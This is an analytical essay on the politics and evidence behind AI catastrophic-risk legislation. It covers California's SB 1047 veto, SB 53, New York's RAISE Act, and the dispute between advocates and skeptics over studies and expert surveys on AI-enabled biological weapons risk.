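Eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto a bill that most Democrats in the state Legislature supported. The two groups shared a party and many constituents, so party and local interests do not explain their disagreement very well.

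Part of the explanation is probably that state legislators and members of Congress were comparing the bill with different alternatives. Wiener repeatedly told state legislators that Congress had failed to act on social media and data privacy. He also recalled that lobbyists had asked him in 2018 to leave net neutrality to Congress, which six years later had still passed no law on it. Legislators who believed him would have expected no law if SB 1047 failed. Members of Congress could reasonably hope to write a better federal law, and they had an interest in keeping national security a federal matter.

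Lofgren and the state legislators also looked at different questions. Lofgren wrote mainly about whether the science of testing was ready, and she had spent longer on that subject than the legislators did at either hearing. They gave more thought to what would happen if they did nothing. In her letters, Lofgren answered the question that the January studies raised, though she didn't use the studies. The legislators mostly passed over that question, so their support is weaker evidence for the advocates' case than the lopsided votes suggest.

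### Newsom's veto message

Newsom began his message of September 29, 2024 by praising the industry. He wrote that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is an overstatement if the figure came from the *Forbes* list that opponents had cited, because that list covers only private firms.

He then rejected the bill, but he also rejected two of the arguments against it. He wrote "I disagree" in response to people who thought there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in regulating the national security side of AI. He thought a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI had argued that such risks were a federal matter, and the eight organizations that wrote to him in August had called the harms entirely theoretical.

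Newsom also accepted the main argument for acting early. Connolly had asked whether lawmakers should wait for a catastrophe, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that they should not, writing, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He wanted safety protocols, guardrails in place before any harm occurred, and clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors".

He justified the veto by saying that the public did not have to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He did not define the phrase, but he probably wanted measurements of how abilities had changed from one generation of models to the next, and a forecast based on them. He did not ask for proof that an existing model was dangerous, the standard many opponents had used.

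By that standard, the advocates' case in 2024 was incomplete. Wiener could cite evidence that more computation reliably improves a model's general performance, but he had no comparable series of measurements for uplift. Arguing that a null result does not show safety would not have helped him, because that argument provides no evidence of whether the danger is growing or how fast.

But the veto also made the missing measurements harder to get. SB 1047 required test records and published audits, and several years of them would have come closer to a trajectory analysis than anything the public had in 2024. Newsom's best answer would have been that the bill attached legal liability to the tests before anyone knew how to interpret the results, but he did not make that argument.

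His other criticisms were about how the bill chose which models to cover. He said its focus on the largest models created "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. This objection was fair because the bill left out models trained on biological data, and it became more persuasive when smaller general-purpose models improved in 2025 and 2026.

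He was less convincing when he complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those questions make sense for software that screens job applicants or patients, but they are a poor guide to biological weapons, because a person planning an attack would use an ordinary chatbot in an ordinary setting. A rule based on where a company deploys its system would miss the danger that worried the advocates. He also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, but most duties in the final text applied to the model's developer and did not depend on how the model was used.

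The message never mentions biological weapons, uplift or the January experiments. Newsom did praise the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national security guidance for guarding against "demonstrable risks". He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. These phrases fit awkwardly with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. A good test can demonstrate a risk before it causes harm, but the risk can't yet be known in the way that deepfakes were in 2024.

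A veto message is a public justification, so it reveals private motives no better than a vote does. Companies, investors and members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and any of them may have influenced him more than the quality of the forecast did. His message still had consequences, because Wiener learned from it what a future bill would have to look like.

### Wiener's answer

Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that some of the leading minds in AI had helped craft the bill and that "any implication that it is not based in empirical evidence is patently absurd." He also mocked Newsom for objecting in his veto message both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough.

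Neither point is very convincing. Experts helped with the bill, but their involvement doesn't measure models' abilities. The release cites a survey in which 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is good evidence of what researchers feared, but weak evidence of what models could do. Newsom's two complaints are also compatible, because a size threshold can both cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

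Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. In July, when Patterson asked him whether the governor would support it, Wiener replied that he eagerly welcomed feedback from the administration. Some of Newsom's objections were easy to address. For example, the Legislature could have restored the clause that covered models performing as well as larger ones, or added a lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order had done.

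He also pointed out that Newsom now conceded the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them, so the next argument would be about what kind of law to pass.

### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a framework for regulation. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's lead writers, had helped write the marginal-risk paper that Lofgren cited.

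Its final report, published in June 2025, nevertheless accepted much of their reasoning about evidence. The group wrote that evidence for policy should include modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms. As an example, it said that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

The example supports the group's correct claim that forecasts can count as evidence, but it makes the case about AI look stronger than it is. Physicists can calculate a bomb's yield from well-tested theory, whereas nobody has a theory that converts a model's test scores into a probability of attack. A skeptic could still reply that this particular forecast was a poor one.

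By June the group had more evidence than Newsom had in September. Developers had reported the results that led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the group's conclusion that the companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories." This was the start of the trajectory Newsom had asked for, but it came from voluntary tests whose results the companies could have stopped publishing at any time.

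The group therefore put most weight on making information public. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that companies report serious incidents. It also supported outside assessment. It pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had known about harms long before the public did. It thought compute thresholds were a useful first filter but should not be the only test. It did not endorse a particular bill.

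This approach matters to the debate over null results mainly because it treats the shortage of evidence as something the state can fix. Opponents had argued that the evidence was too thin to justify a law, and the working group responded by proposing one that would mainly produce evidence.

### SB 53

Wiener told an Assembly committee in 2025 that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had led to the working group, according to CalMatters. He based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

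The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 before it included duties on large developers, so the vote is not evidence of what senators thought of safety duties. When Bennett (2025) wrote the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* in July, the bill was mainly about the public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. Wiener added the duties afterward. The committee's September analysis of the much larger bill reported the same 37–0 vote.

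SB 53 replaced most of the earlier bill's requirements with disclosure:

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Before release | Assess the risk, take reasonable care, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report that summarizes the risk assessment |
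| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

The fines are smaller but easier to impose, because the Attorney General does not have to wait until someone is in danger.

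This is close to what Patterson had asked for in July 2024, which was testing and reporting without heavy penalties. It also follows the advocates' argument about the burden of regulation more closely than SB 1047 did. A developer whose models never become dangerous has to publish documents and report incidents, but it can release whatever it likes. Such a law will prevent the release of few harmless models, and lost releases were the largest harm cited in the case against SB 1047.

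The law does less if the danger is real, because it doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then, and it must follow that framework. The state can therefore enforce an if-then commitment, but the company chooses both the trigger and the response, so a framework can be strict or permit almost anything. Senator Scott Wiener's office described this as turning voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field", but the law doesn't require the frameworks to be equally strict.

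SB 53 also settled two older disputes. It covers catastrophic harm from weapons, cyberattacks and models that act without meaningful human control, so lawmakers kept the advocates' concern with future models and agents. Like SB 1047, it excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so lawmakers also kept the idea of marginal risk.

SB 53 also kept the weakest part of SB 1047, the threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that. Starting in 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them.

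### New York and the letter on pacing

In June 2025, New York's Legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required large developers to write safety protocols and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislators had accepted the argument for acting before a disaster and were willing to let the state stop a release because of it.

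Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition on release and made disclosure and reporting the main duties. New York kept a stricter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and created an office to oversee the law.

In both states, legislators passed a rule against releasing dangerous models and the governor refused to accept it. Hochul had California's law to copy, so her decision was not fully independent. Still, the refusals suggest how far the advocates' arguments persuaded the governors. Both agreed that future models might be dangerous and that companies should have to show how they test them, but neither would accept that forecast as grounds for a legal limit on what a company could release.

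In 2026 Wiener, Bores and other legislators went beyond disclosure in a letter asking AI labs to agree on the pace of development. The request makes sense only if the main danger comes from models that nobody has built yet, which is the forecast behind SB 1047. It cannot rest on the argument that precautions do little harm if the danger never comes, because a slower pace delays useful models even if none turns out to be dangerous, unless the labs slow down only when their tests find a problem. Legislators could ask for this more easily in a letter, which binds nobody, than in a bill that a governor had to sign.

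## Did the arguments persuade the skeptics?

California's legislators could vote for a law without settling what the evidence showed. Researchers and commentators who doubted the warnings could be more specific about their doubts, which varied. Some thought nobody had shown that AI added to the danger. Others thought existing tests could not show whether it did, or that laboratories, materials and public institutions mattered more than models. The more careful skeptics accepted that future models might be dangerous, and some had done so before SB 1047 existed. Far fewer accepted that this justified legal limits on developers.

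### Critics of the evidence

In November 2023, two months before RAND and OpenAI published their experiments, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted *Propaganda or Science* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. 1a3orn had checked the sources on biological weapons cited in a GovAI paper, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn argued that biological weapons were a reason to ban open models only if two things were true. The models had to supply information that people could not easily get elsewhere, which is the idea behind marginal risk, and the lack of that information had to be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium instead of censoring physics textbooks.

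None of the sources convinced 1a3orn of either point. A surprising number led back to one experiment in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics, with no comparison group using only the internet. The best evidence came from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress that models could already fill in some of the harder steps in making a weapon, though unreliably, and might fill in all of them within two to three years. 1a3orn called such statements "more than zero evidence" about future models, but objected that Anthropic had not published the data behind them.

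Amodei's forecast was specific enough to check. About three years later, Anthropic judged that its best models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so by the company's own account he was roughly right. 1a3orn's objection still partly applies, because Anthropic made that judgment itself, mostly from work done on paper or on a screen.

Several readers replied that 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making, because the GovAI authors had written in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn agreed that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. But 1a3orn noted that the GovAI paper made factual claims about models that were an indefinite time away, while giving policy advice for the present or near future.

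One supporter of open models conceded more, saying that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was ultimately "a losing argument" because AI was getting better at many things and weapons were unlikely to be an exception. This commenter wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with work in general, arguing that nobody would ban paper because weapon makers take notes on it.

That standard is sensible for a paper, but it is a poor way to judge pandemic risk. A model that speeds up vaccine research and weapon making equally could still leave people worse off, because a virus can spread around the world before a vaccine finishes its trials. Another commenter proposed asking whether a model helps attackers more than defenders, which is closer to what the public needs to know.

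The argument then turned to secret evidence, so no published study could settle it. An employee of SecureBio wrote that biosecurity researchers hold some of their views because of information they think is too dangerous to share, but admitted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that an organization seeking laws on the basis of secret evidence has to be beyond reproach, and should pay critics it trusts to work with it and check its reasoning. That is a fair demand, because otherwise outsiders can only trust the researchers or ignore them.

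RAND and OpenAI soon made the missing comparison with the internet, and their results supported 1a3orn's doubts about the models available then. In December 2024, three months after Newsom's veto, Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and 12 co-authors reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They described an attack as a chain of steps from malicious intent, through a pathogen's genetic data, to a live organism and its release. Access to information helps with an early step. They knew of no experiment testing whether that help makes the later steps more likely to succeed.

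They nevertheless wrote that dismissing AI's potential to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they called the harm "a future risk rather than an immediate threat." They agreed with most of what Wiener had told the Senate committee in April, but disagreed with him about what to do. They wanted policy to focus on precise accounts of how a model could lead to physical harm, and they opposed mandating assessments that lacked a sound theory or method. This is a good objection to the claim that testing duties cost little, because a law that requires the wrong tests wastes money and may falsely reassure people.

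Their other main recommendation was to concentrate on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models. That advice soon looked doubtful. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to test hands-on knowledge. But the test only required o3 to answer questions. The reviewers' emphasis on the later parts of the chain was better supported, since beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial got little measurable help with the full set of core tasks.

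### Critics of the tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, giving skeptics new tests to criticize. On June 13, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published. They doubted that the results showed amateurs could build weapons, but they still called Anthropic's decision "largely justified".

They reasoned that the tests made the danger plausible but did not show how large it was. They considered two objections that the tests did not fully answer. One was that laboratory work depends on physical skill that people learn only by doing it, but they noted that expert virologists did not seem to treat this skill as much more important than the other obstacles. The other was that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, but they noted that many people already have access to laboratories. They thought that requiring companies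 to answer both objections before acting might be too high a standard.

Ho and Berg applied the advocates' point about null results to the companies' own tests. But they were judging a voluntary precaution and did not say that a law should require one.

Ho and Berg's review supports a disclosure law more strongly than a safeguards law. They pointed out that a company has reasons to test or report too little, since a worrying result can delay a product. Anthropic had described ten biological tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

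The skeptics doubted that even laboratory trials would settle the matter. A trial could exaggerate the danger by giving participants a laboratory that a terrorist would have to build, or understate it by ending too soon or recruiting people less motivated than a terrorist. Active Site's trial had all of these features, so each side had a reason to discount its result.

### Institutions and physical obstacles

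Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, disagree more broadly with the safety advocates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to put inventions to use. They recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They also wanted governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal, which is much of what advocates of testing wanted.

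Resilience means spreading defenses across society. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. But the follow-up warns that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may "be forced to take extraordinary actions", including nonproliferation measures.

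For biological weapons, the obvious example of resilience is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many biosecurity experts agree with the skeptics that resilience is important. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of what people should do to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who studies biological risk, agreed that effort is best spent on closing basic gaps in biosecurity.

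In early 2026, no federal rule required DNA suppliers to screen orders. President Biden's 2023 order would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that did, but President Trump rescinded it. Trump's own order set a deadline for a new framework, which passed without one. Two senators then introduced a bill on screening. Controlling the physical tools may well be better than regulating models, but that is a weak reason to oppose a law on models while nobody is controlling the tools.

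In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organization to develop this position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses beyond making models behave well and restricting who has them. They write that resilience "must become central."

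These skeptics also expect much stronger models, but they argue that if anyone will be able to get one, imposing a duty on a few large developers can only delay the danger. The argument is strong in biology, because once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, physical defenses are most of the protection left.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its abilities because they think human organizations change slowly. A weakness of this argument is that the organizations that would have to screen DNA orders, watch for outbreaks and produce vaccines also change slowly, and a terrorist with a good model does not have to wait for them. The three do accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, and testing before release is one modest way to do that.

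### Who has to prove what?

These disagreements stem from a dispute about who should have to produce evidence, and how much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio led, found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. It described the real-world effect as unclear, partly because key evidence is confidential and the law often forbids the most relevant tests. Kapoor, Bommasani, Casper and Ho were among its authors, so people with quite different views on regulation could agree on these points.

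The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Both sides can accept this description, because it leaves open which mistake is worse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took a side, arguing that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favors doing nothing and makes the evidence harder to get. Stephen Casper had helped write *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* two months earlier. He could consistently hold that the research showed no immediate danger and that this was a reason for rules that would produce better research.

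They first argued that the existing evidence was likely to be one-sided, because companies choose what to disclose and harms that are hard to measure get less study. An unprecedented disaster also leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and they think that record helped engineers discount safety warnings. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

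Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to keep records or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accepted that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they thought it was a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

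SB 1047 combined a substantive rule, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with process rules requiring test records, audits and incident reports. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process measures that would generate evidence. The bill had contained versions of many of them, including one that let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. SB 53, which relies on disclosure, is much closer to what they recommended.

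The distinction also brings Casper and colleagues closer to Bommasani. In 2024 he and 16 co-authors had written that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues treated that article as an example of the problem, but a duty to publish test results is not a major commitment, so the two positions conflict mainly over rules such as SB 1047's ban on release.

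Casper and colleagues were less convincing when they minimized the burden of process rules. They reasonably described the downside of a registration duty as some extra paperwork. But they also argued that wider duties to document risks would make developers more careful, because the public and the courts could examine the documents. If fear of lawsuits is strong enough to have that effect, it may also lead careful developers to hold back harmless models. Andreessen Horowitz had worried about this in August 2024.

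The advocates' historical comparisons also need some caution. They compare a congressional witness's 1965 demand for more evidence about tobacco with the House Democrats' 2024 letter on SB 1047, and the two do sound alike. But people also demand more evidence about dangers that turn out to be small, and those demands are usually forgotten. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse such a demand, but not that the House Democrats were wrong.

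Each side has also questioned the other's financial ties. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI firms. 1a3orn had complained that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, had paid for much of the research behind the bioweapons warnings. A commenter who worked for an organization it funded replied that they could recall only one case in which Open Philanthropy had asked for a specific project. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

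The skeptics' main answer is that the same reasoning would justify rules against any harm that someone can imagine. In a 2023 paper, Gopal and colleagues argued that language models make dangerous information easier to find and understand, even if it is available elsewhere. 1a3orn rewrote the passage with Google in place of language models. The new version was just as plausible, and almost nobody thinks it would justify outlawing search engines. In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the point about AI policy generally, writing that regulators should take new approaches only after they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

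The objection succeeds against a ban based only on imagined dangers, and it also has some force against process rules. If testing a model for one danger costs $5 million, requiring tests for 100 imagined dangers would add $500 million to the cost of every model, even though each test looks cheap by itself.

Lawmakers need a way to choose which dangers to test for. They can ask whether there is a plausible route to the harm, whether the relevant ability is improving, and how bad the harm would be. By these criteria, the case for testing for biological weapons risk was reasonably strong in 2024, mostly because a pandemic could be so destructive. It became much stronger after 2025, when researchers measured clear gains on written plans and biology questions. The case for testing a search engine would have been weaker on the second question, because its help with weapons was not growing each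 year as models' test scores were.

The advocates never really answered another of the skeptics' worries. 1a3orn would have been much less worried about regulation if it were temporary, or if its limits loosened after tests found no danger, but expected regulators to be cautious and limits to tighten. In reply to a similar worry, Casper and colleagues wrote that any later rules would come from people acting on the evidence. That reply covers tests that find danger but barely addresses tests that find none, and California's legislators had removed the exemption that would have rewarded a finding of no danger.

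### Who changed their mind?

Few people announced that the arguments had persuaded them. Lofgren, CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, and none of them seems to have said publicly that later results changed their view of the bill. No leading advocate seems to have said publicly that Active Site's null result made them less worried.

The clearest changes came from companies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes OpenAI's 2024 judgment that its o1-preview and o1-mini models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had placed safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's demonstrated abilities, whereas in May 2025 it had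 said only that it could not rule out the danger. Advocates had predicted this kind of change. The later judgments were about newer models, so neither company had to admit that it had been wrong in 2024.

RAND published a much more alarming paper at the end of 2025 than it had in January 2024, but Brent and McKelvey wrote only the later one. So opinion within an institution can shift without any of its researchers changing their minds.

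Among individual researchers, Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li came closest to changing position. Li had opposed SB 1047, but in June 2025 both signed the California working group's report, which recommended disclosure. Neither had to reverse a position, because someone can oppose liability for a model's harms and still support publishing its test results.

Narayanan and Kapoor changed their emphasis. In April 2025 they mostly explained why AI's effects would be slow, and they rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates. In November 2026 they still expected slow institutions to hold back AI's effects, but they wrote that they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They planned regular tests for early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. They now want the kind of repeated measurement that Newsom had found missing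 in 2024, though for a different risk.

### What the surveys found

Surveys record changes of opinion better, because they put the same question to many people and some answer it twice. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong records, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results.

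A second survey accompanied Active Site's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 experts and forecasters before the results came out and 65 of them again afterward. They asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including accidental releases. The table gives the median estimates, for experts only in the first survey and for all respondents in the second:

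| Survey | Situation | Chance of an outbreak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| Williams and colleagues | The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |
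| Parry and colleagues | Before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues | After the results | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | If a later trial found 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.7% |

Most respondents to the first survey thought that AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This supports one of the advocates' arguments, Wiener and Bengio's warning that people might underestimate how fast models would improve.

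The forecast also supports those who want physical defenses. The experts expected safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders to remove about 90% of the added risk. This estimate covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

The second survey gives the skeptics some support. After learning that the models had not helped beginners complete the core tasks, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Most respondents had expected the models to help much more than they did. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Their median prediction was that 40% of beginners with models would succeed, but only about 5% did. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between them and the other groups may be partly chance.

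Comparing the two surveys raises doubt about what experts say would change their minds. The first group said a model matching the best virologists would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. A model had matched them before the second survey began, yet that group's starting estimate was still 0.3%. This does not prove inconsistency, because the groups and questions differed. A test score may look more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and no attack has followed.

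The respondents' estimates also differed from one another far more than any result changed them. Before the respondents saw the trial's results, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial would find. The median prediction was that 7% of beginners using models would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Even if the 2030 prediction is right, a new trial of the same size would probably not settle the argument. With 77 people in each group and a 6.6% success rate among those using only the internet, it would fail to detect a rise to 11% more than 80% of the time.
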